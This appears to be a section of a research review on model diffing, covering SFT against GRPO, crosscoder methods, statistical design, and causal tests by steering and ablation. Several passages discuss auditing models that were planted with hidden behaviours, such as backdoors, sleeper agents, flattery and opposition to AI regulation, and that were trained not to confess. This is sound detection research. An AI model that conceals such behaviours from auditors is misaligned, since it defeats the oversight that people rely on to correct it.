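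Chen, Razin and colleagues also removed parts of GRPO. Dropping the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation, forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO in most cases. They often learned less, though, which could itself reduce forgetting.

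Shenfeld and colleagues separated two ingredients that GRPO combines, fresh answers and learning from wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on science questions with four methods:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers from other models | SFT | SimPO |
| Fresh answers from the model itself | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |

The two methods in each row behaved alike. Fresh answers reduced forgetting, and wrong answers made little difference. With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE samples an answer, discards it if it is wrong, and otherwise raises its probability exactly as SFT would. The two methods in the left column therefore differ only in where the answers come from, so the line between "data" and "objective" is partly a matter of definition. Someone who counts fresh sampling as part of reinforcement learning can credit its effects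 to the method, but should state that definition.

There is a mathematical reason why a model's own answers might change it less. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives to answer *y*, and let *c* be its total probability of answering correctly. Keeping only its correct answers gives the distribution *p*(*y*)/*c*. For any distribution *q* that contains only correct answers,

KL(*q*‖*p*) = KL(*q*‖*p*/*c*) − ln *c*

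where KL(*q*‖*p*) is the average of ln *q*(*y*) − ln *p*(*y*) over answers drawn from *q*. The last term is the same for every *q*, and the term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*/*c*. The model's own correct answers are therefore the closest target that is always right.

For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 0.1% are both correct and in a particular teacher's style. Training the model towards its own correct answers moves it a distance of −ln 0.4, or about 0.9. Training it towards only correct answers in the teacher's style moves it −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, for the same accuracy.

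This argument is incomplete, because SFT on a fixed set of the model's own correct answers has the same nearby target and still caused severe forgetting. On the instruction task, it left Llama 3.2 1B with a KL divergence of 52.4 from its starting point, compared with 61.1 for SFT on the teacher's answers and 2.6 for GRPO. The model may have memorised its own answers and overshot the target because it trained twice on at most five of them per question. Fresh samples would make both harder.

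Learning rates also complicate this evidence. Chen, Razin and colleagues list one rate for each model, with no separate values for SFT and GRPO, which is a fairer comparison than one where the rates differ fiftyfold. But the rate for the two small models in the table was 0.0001, which is high for SFT and may have caused some of the forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues report the closest result on a model's internals. They ran Wikipedia paragraphs through SFT and reinforcement learning models with similar accuracy on the new task, and measured whether paragraphs that were neighbours in the base model's activations stayed neighbours. The score, which is 1 when the arrangement is unchanged, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. This agrees with the finding that SFT changes more features, but the answers used for SFT came from other models, so the comparison has the same confound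 as the feature counts.

### A four-arm version of the SFT and GRPO study

The study by Shi and colleagues could separate these explanations with two more groups of models. All four groups, or arms, would start from the same checkpoint and use the same problems:

- **Teacher SFT** trains on correct solutions by Qwen3 32B.
- **Own-answer SFT** trains on correct solutions that the base model wrote before training.
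- **GRPO** rewards correct final answers.
- **Random-reward GRPO** rewards answers by coin toss.

Four arms give six pairwise contrasts, which are not equally informative.

| Contrast | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Teacher SFT and own-answer SFT | Who wrote the answers, including their style and length |
| Own-answer SFT and GRPO | Fresh sampling, wrong answers and GRPO's update rule, taken together |
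| GRPO and random-reward GRPO | Whether the rewards track correctness |
| Teacher SFT and GRPO | The original recipe effect |
| Own-answer SFT and random-reward GRPO | A mixture of training method and information about correctness |
| Teacher SFT and random-reward GRPO | Little in particular, since almost everything differs |

The first two contrasts add up to the original recipe effect. The next table gives two invented outcomes. For each arm, it shows the number of new features that remain after a check against the base model.

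| Arm | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher SFT | 120 | 120 |
| Own-answer SFT | 40 | 110 |
| GRPO | 30 | 30 |
| Random-reward GRPO | 25 | 10 |

In both outcomes, the gap between teacher SFT and GRPO is 90 features, and the original design can detect only this gap. In outcome A, 80 of the 90 disappear when the model writes its own answers, so those 80 come from imitating a teacher rather than from SFT in general. GRPO also produces nearly as many features with random rewards, so correctness has little to do with them. In outcome B, replacing the teacher's answers with the model's own removes only 10 of the 90, and the other 80 depend on how the model trains on its own answers. Information about correctness accounts for 20 of GRPO's 30 features.

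If outcome B occurred, we would need another arm, because going from own-answer SFT to GRPO changes several things at once. SFT with new answers at each epoch would show how much the result depends on fresh sampling. REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones would sample at every step instead of every epoch, still without learning from wrong answers.

The split between the effects of the solutions' author and the training method applies only to this sequence of changes from one recipe to the other. GRPO trains a model on its own current answers, so it can't use a teacher's fixed solutions instead. The design therefore doesn't show whether the solutions' author would matter as much under GRPO as under SFT.

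The base model's own correct solutions exist only for problems it can sometimes solve. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts have a 34% chance of producing at least one correct solution. Without a restriction on the problems used, teacher SFT would train on harder problems than own-answer SFT. All four arms should therefore use only the problems that the base model solved at least once, and both SFT arms should have the same number of solutions for each problem.

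All the arms also need the same learning rate, and ideally the comparison would be repeated at two or three rates at which GRPO trains stably. Chen, Razin and colleagues used 0.000005 for their 7B and 8B models, which would be a sensible starting point. A separate teacher SFT run at the original 0.00005 would show how much of the published gap came from the learning rate. The text used to train the crosscoders should include equal amounts of the teacher's solutions and the base model's own, so that it doesn't favour either style.

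### How many seeds the design needs

Testing all six contrasts takes at least five seeds per arm, or 20 training runs. With four seeds per arm, the smallest possible *p*-value for one contrast is 1/35, as it was for SFT against DPO. But six comparisons give six chances of a false positive. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, multiplies each *p*-value by the number of comparisons, which raises the smallest possible value to 6/35, or about 0.17, however large the differences are.

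With five seeds per arm, there are 252 ways to divide the ten runs into two groups of five. Only two of them separate the arms completely, so the smallest possible p-value for one contrast is 2/252, or about 0.008. Multiplying by six to correct for six contrasts gives about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

| Seeds per arm | Total runs | One contrast | Three contrasts | Six contrasts |
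|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.029 | 0.086 | 0.171 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 24 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

If the study tests all six contrasts with five seeds per model, a contrast can be significant only when the two groups of runs don't overlap at all. If the lowest teacher SFT run falls just below the highest GRPO run, with no other overlap, a rank-based test gives p = 4/252, which becomes 0.095 after correction. Random-reward runs vary so much that an overlap like this could easily occur in any contrast that includes them.

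Choosing the contrasts in advance takes less compute than adding seeds. The first three in the list of contrasts answer the main questions, and correcting for three instead of six lowers the corrected p-value of that near-perfect result to 12/252, or 0.048. Researchers must choose those three before seeing any results, because picking the three largest differences afterwards would bring back the problem the correction is meant to solve.

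## Can the comparison recover a known change, and does the changed feature affect behaviour?

Some diffing methods recover most planted changes, but researchers have rarely measured how often they produce false positives. Experiments that switch a changed feature on or off can show that it affects behaviour, if random features don't have the same effect. These experiments don't show which part of training produced the feature.

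### Positive and negative controls

In a positive control, the researcher knows there is a difference to find. Typically, they fine-tune a model to have a particular behaviour and check whether the diffing method detects it. In a negative control, the method should not detect the planted behaviour. The researcher might compare two training runs of the same recipe, or a base model with a harmless fine-tune. The harmless fine-tune will show real changes, but none should resemble the planted behaviour.

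A high success rate on positive controls means little if the false-alarm rate is unknown. Suppose one in ten of the models that reach an auditor has a hidden behaviour, and a method flags 90% of those. If it also flags 10% of the harmless models, half of the flagged models have a hidden behaviour. If it flags 80% of the harmless models, only 11% of the flagged models do. This problem arose in the sleeper-agent study, where the method flagged more features for an ordinary pretrained model than for the sleeper agent.

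Similarly, failing to find a change means little if the method can't find a change known to be there. On function-calling prompts, where even SFT didn't stand out, Chen and colleagues could have detected only shifts of about 0.081 or more in the overlap, three times the shift SFT caused on general text. They therefore drew no conclusion from GRPO not standing out there either.

A positive control also tests a method only on the kind of change that the researcher planted. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* tested its detector on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. The probability that a backdoored model scored higher than a harmless one was 0.232, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the detector usually ranked the backdoored models as safer. Adding a backdoor reference to the method raised the probability to 0.721.

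### Ten planted changes, ten recovered

*Delta-Crosscoder* presents a crosscoder designed for narrow fine-tuning. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss narrow changes because a rare feature does little to reduce the reconstruction error. The new design reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the two models, and adds a term to the loss:

‖(*h′* − *h*) − Σ *z*ᵢ(*d′*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)‖²

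The sum includes only the reserved features, so these features must account for the change in activations. To make that change larger, the researchers had each model answer a set of prompts, then ran the answers through both models.

The method was tested on ten model organisms, using the three reserved features most specific to each fine-tuned model. An organism counted as recovered if one of these features could steer the model's behaviour and was most active on relevant text. The table compares the results with those of two older designs, one with designated shared features and one with BatchTopK (*k* = 200).

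| Planted change | Organisms | *Delta-Crosscoder* | Designated shared features | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts, Llama | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A secret word, Gemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liking for cats, learned from numbers, Qwen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful advice, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

The BatchTopK total follows the paper's list of recovered organisms, although its discussion gives the number as four.

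Succeeding on all ten organisms is a good result, but the newer design's advantage over the older one is less certain than it looks. Three of the four organisms on which only the newer design succeeded are Llama models that learned to give harmful advice, so they may amount to one success rather than three. Even if all ten organisms were independent and the two designs were equally good, there would be a one in eight chance that all four disagreements favoured the same design.

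By default, the crosscoder's training text included the organism's own fine-tuning data when it was available. An auditor who had that data could read it instead of using the crosscoder. The researchers repeated two of the test cases without the data and found features with the same effects, which suggests that the method doesn't need it. However, the score of ten out of ten comes from the version that used the data.

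The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but its definition counts misses, meaning organisms for which a method found no useful feature. Its description of the three selected features is closer to a false-positive rate. In most cases, only the top-ranked feature affected the behaviour, so a researcher who reported all three as causes would have been wrong about two.

Unlike most crosscoder papers, the study included one real negative control. The researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and every reserved feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means the feature is shared. But identical models are an easy test for a crosscoder, and the researchers didn't test two reruns or a harmless fine-tune.

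The organisms may also be too easy a test, since narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces, as *Diff Mining* (2026) also notes. Some of those traces come from how the training data was made. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a method that compares two models' next-word predictions and recovers planted facts word for word. The method also recovered the name "Elena Rodriguez" from models trained on four unrelated subjects, because the language model that wrote the training documents kept using it. A method could pass a positive control by detecting such repeated details, so a good negative control would use harmless documents from the same source.

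### Success depends on how the behaviour was trained in

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of positive controls. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either SFT or KTO. This gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

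An AI agent questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the investigated model then continued as plain text.

Most of that gain came from the models trained on documents, where the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after SFT against confession and 82.6% after KTO. On models trained on conversations, it helped only modestly after SFT and hardly at all after KTO. Tools that used the model's activations also helped more when the behaviour came from documents. Among models trained with SFT against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for behaviours learned from documents, but left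 it at about 34% for those learned from conversations.

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. However, this didn't test model diffing, because the agent saw only the features active in the fine-tuned model, with no comparison to the base model.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* did make that comparison on the same 56 models and found the same split. Its method keeps only the strongest direction of each weight update. The method worked much better than earlier ones on the models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on those trained on conversations.

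The documents state the behaviour, so a tool may succeed by recovering a description the model has read, which a model that learned from examples wouldn't have. There were also 40,000 documents but only 6,000 conversations, half of which were ordinary chat, and mixing in ordinary data is known to weaken the traces of narrow training. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that a method tested only on models trained on documents may fail on a model that learned its behaviour from examples, as in ordinary SFT.

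*WaXup* (2026), which trains models to describe their own hidden behaviours, achieved its largest gains on conversation-trained models, at 5.1 and 7.3 percentage points, so these models aren't harder for every method to improve on.

The planted behaviour also needs checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against their starting model, Qwen3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% interval for its lead over Qwen3 had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. If a diffing method finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the behaviour was only weakly planted.

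### Can a language model find the difference from the outputs alone?

Comparing two models' answers can reveal many of the differences between them and takes fewer resources than looking inside the models, so a method that looks inside should have to do better. Kempf and colleagues collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed. They then grouped the descriptions and summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives more dangerous advice".

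They compared this with an SAE-based method that uses the same answers. The SAE-based method runs both sets of answers through a third model and looks for SAE features that are active more often on one set. On 500 new prompts, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate and applied about equally often, but the language model's were usually more general. For example, when comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that one used more tables, while the SAE-based method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

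Both methods recovered one of two planted behaviours, the harmful advice given by a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The harmful-advice hypothesis always identified the right model when it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the answers. Only the language model detected a much more obvious change, a drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68.

Neither method found the second behaviour, a Gemma model's learned assumption that the user was female. Both methods instead found that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed. These differences were real side effects of fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues later found that none of the answers stated the assumption, so no method that uses only the answers could have detected it.

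Neither method used the internals of the models under comparison, so the result doesn't show that crosscoders are unnecessary. Internal access might help in cases like the Gemma model. A crosscoder study could show this by running the language-model comparison on the same pair of models and reporting what the crosscoder found that the comparison missed.

### Steering and ablation

After finding a changed feature, the researcher can test whether it affects behaviour. Steering adds the feature's direction *d* to the activations *h* while the model runs, replacing *h* with *h* + *sd*, where *s* sets the strength. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, replacing *h* with *h* − *zd*, where *z* is the feature's value. A gentler version changes the feature's value from *z* to the value it had on some other text, so that the activations stay closer to normal.

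Either intervention disturbs the model, and disturbing a model usually changes its answers. The right comparison is with random features that disturb it about as much. For ablation, a rough estimate of the disturbance per token is

*n* × *f* × *a*²

where *n* is the number of features, *f* is the share of tokens on which each is active, and *a* is the typical length of *zd* when it is active. (This treats the directions as being at right angles.) Suppose a researcher ablates 50 features that are active on 10% of tokens with *a* = 4. The estimate is 50 × 0.1 × 16 = 80. For 50 random features that are active on 1% of tokens with *a* = 1, it is 0.5, which is 160 times smaller. Almost any 50 common, strong features would beat that control, so the random set should match in number, activation frequency and size.

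Experiments on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, show how much a random control can matter. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) studied the heads that let a model continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B … A". In OLMoE 1B-7B, ablating four of these heads cut accuracy from 4.8% to zero. But ablating random heads from the same layers cut it to 1.3%, so most of the drop wasn't specific to the chosen heads.

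### One random draw can mislead

In another model, Pythia 1B, Xu found that the random control was unreliable. The model got 4.05% of the patterns right before any ablation and 36.05% after Xu ablated a random set of heads. With eight other random sets, accuracy averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu tried several explanations for the rise but couldn't find a consistent cause.

Ablating the heads that Xu had selected by the same rule reduced accuracy to zero. The apparent effect is 36 percentage points relative to the first random set, 8 points relative to the average of the other eight, and less than one point relative to the lowest of them. A study that drew only one random set could have reported an effect of 36 points or of less than one.

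Xu recommends at least five draws when the random set's effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction, and considers one draw enough when it is small. But one draw can't show how much the effect varies between draws, and more draws take little compute because they require no training. As with reruns, 19 draws are enough to reach a *p*-value of 0.05 if the selected features have a larger effect than every random set.

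### Fifty features and no random control

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi and colleagues make the strongest causal claim about reinforcement learning in this literature. They asked why GRPO training on mathematics also improved answers to other questions. For each of five tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the GRPO model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the GRPO model at the last token. Fifty features met this criterion on all five tests for Qwen3 4B, and 16 did for Qwen2.5 7B.

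They then set these features to zero in the GRPO model, and separately fixed them at a high value (3.0) in the base model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions selected in the same way. They did not use the last two tests to choose the features.

| Test | Zeroed in GRPO model: Qwen3 4B | Zeroed in GRPO model: Qwen2.5 7B | Amplified in base: Qwen3 4B | Amplified in base: Qwen2.5 7B |
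|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that these features control generalisation, but they report no random-feature control. Such a control is especially important here because they chose questions on which the GRPO model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. Because PIQA questions have only two possible answers, any change to the base model's answer makes it correct. The gains of 28.2 and 32.9 points therefore show only that amplification changed about 30% of the base model's answers.

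Guessing doesn't easily explain every result. A model that answered four-option questions at random would get 25% right, but amplification raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on SciQ by 55.6 points, so the features may well do something useful. To find out how much, the researchers could amplify and zero matched random features on the same questions. They could also include the questions the base model already answered correctly, since amplification might spoil as many answers as it fixes.

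The experiment also doesn't test whether the effect is specific to GRPO. Shi and colleagues didn't run the same interventions on their SFT model, and they had no model trained with random rewards.

### A changed link between features, but the same effect

Chen and colleagues ran a more careful causal test of the changes they had found after SFT, and fixed the analysis in advance. They compared the strongest links between features in the base model with those in the SFT model, and listed two sets of layer-14 features, one found only in the SFT model's links and one found only in the base model's. On 4,816 new prompts, they replaced each set's values with values from another prompt and measured the change in the model's next-word prediction as a KL divergence. Each set had a random control with the same number of features and similar activation frequencies.

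With 10,000 links, disturbing the SFT-only features changed the SFT model's predictions on average 12 times as much as disturbing the random ones. The ratio of the medians was only 3.5, so a minority of prompts with very large effects contributed much of the average. The random features weren't matched for activation size, and the strongest links tend to involve features with large activations, so activation size may explain part of the gap.

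These ratios show that the features matter, but they don't show that the features matter *because of SFT*. For that, Chen and colleagues calculated an interaction. Let Δ(model, set) be the average change in predictions. Then

*J* = [Δ(SFT, SFT-only) − Δ(SFT, base-only)] − [Δ(base, SFT-only) − Δ(base, base-only)]

If SFT had made its own features more important, *J* would be positive. They repeated the test with three different link counts and calculated *J* only if each set beat its random control in its own model.

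| Links kept | SFT-only against random, in SFT model | Base-only against random, in base model | *J* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 times | 0.3 times | not calculated |
| 5,000 | 22 times | 2.0 times | −0.027 (−0.033 to −0.022) |
| 10,000 | 12 times | 7.9 times | −0.016 (−0.022 to −0.011) |

*J* was negative both times. With 5,000 links, disturbing the SFT-only features changed the SFT model's predictions by 0.549 and the base model's by 0.581. The features that seemed specific to SFT therefore affected the base model's predictions at least as much. Chen and colleagues no longer describe the change as "rewiring" and claim only that SFT changed which features are active together.

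An earlier test by Chen and colleagues had a similar result for a single feature, the common feature for numbers and markup. When they ablated the boilerplate features, the common feature became 4.9% stronger in the base model and 5.7% stronger in the SFT model. The boilerplate features were therefore suppressing it slightly in both models, and no less after SFT, although the weakened links from them to it might suggest that SFT had cut a connection.

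The pilot for the main test also shows why the random features need to match the SFT-only features in activation frequency. It estimated frequency from a single 64-token prompt, so all features that were inactive on that prompt looked equally rare. The SFT-only features then seemed to have 65 times the effect of random ones in the base model. In the full test, the random features' effect in that model rose from 0.008 to 0.027 while the SFT-only features' effect hardly changed, so the ratio fell to about 22. Chen and colleagues also changed the prompts and how they loaded the model, so better matching may not explain the whole difference.

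### What steering can't show about a feature's origin

Successful steering shows that adding a direction can change what a model writes, but the direction may have existed before fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* steered the base models as well as the fine-tuned ones. One fine-tuned model had learned false facts about baking. Its base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but agreed after the fine-tuned model's cake feature was added. The features for harmful advice also worked in the base models. The paper interprets the harmful-advice result as a sign that the base model already had the capability and that fine-tuning activated it. Shi and colleagues interpret their amplification results similarly.

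That interpretation is plausible, but steering alone doesn't establish it. The crosscoder learned the direction partly from the fine-tuned model's activations, so adding it to the base may introduce something that the base lacked before fine-tuning. A researcher can test whether the base already used the direction by measuring how strongly it appears in the base's own activations on ordinary text. If the added vector is much larger than any the model produces along that direction by itself, its effect may also differ from what the direction normally does.

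A more direct test is to set the feature in the fine-tuned model to its value in the base model on the same text. Suppose a DPO model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and its base refuses 15%. If resetting the refusal feature lowers the rate to 25%, and resetting matched random features leaves it near 90%, then most of the new behaviour depends on the change in that feature. Attributing the change to DPO would still require a control trained by SFT on the same refusals.
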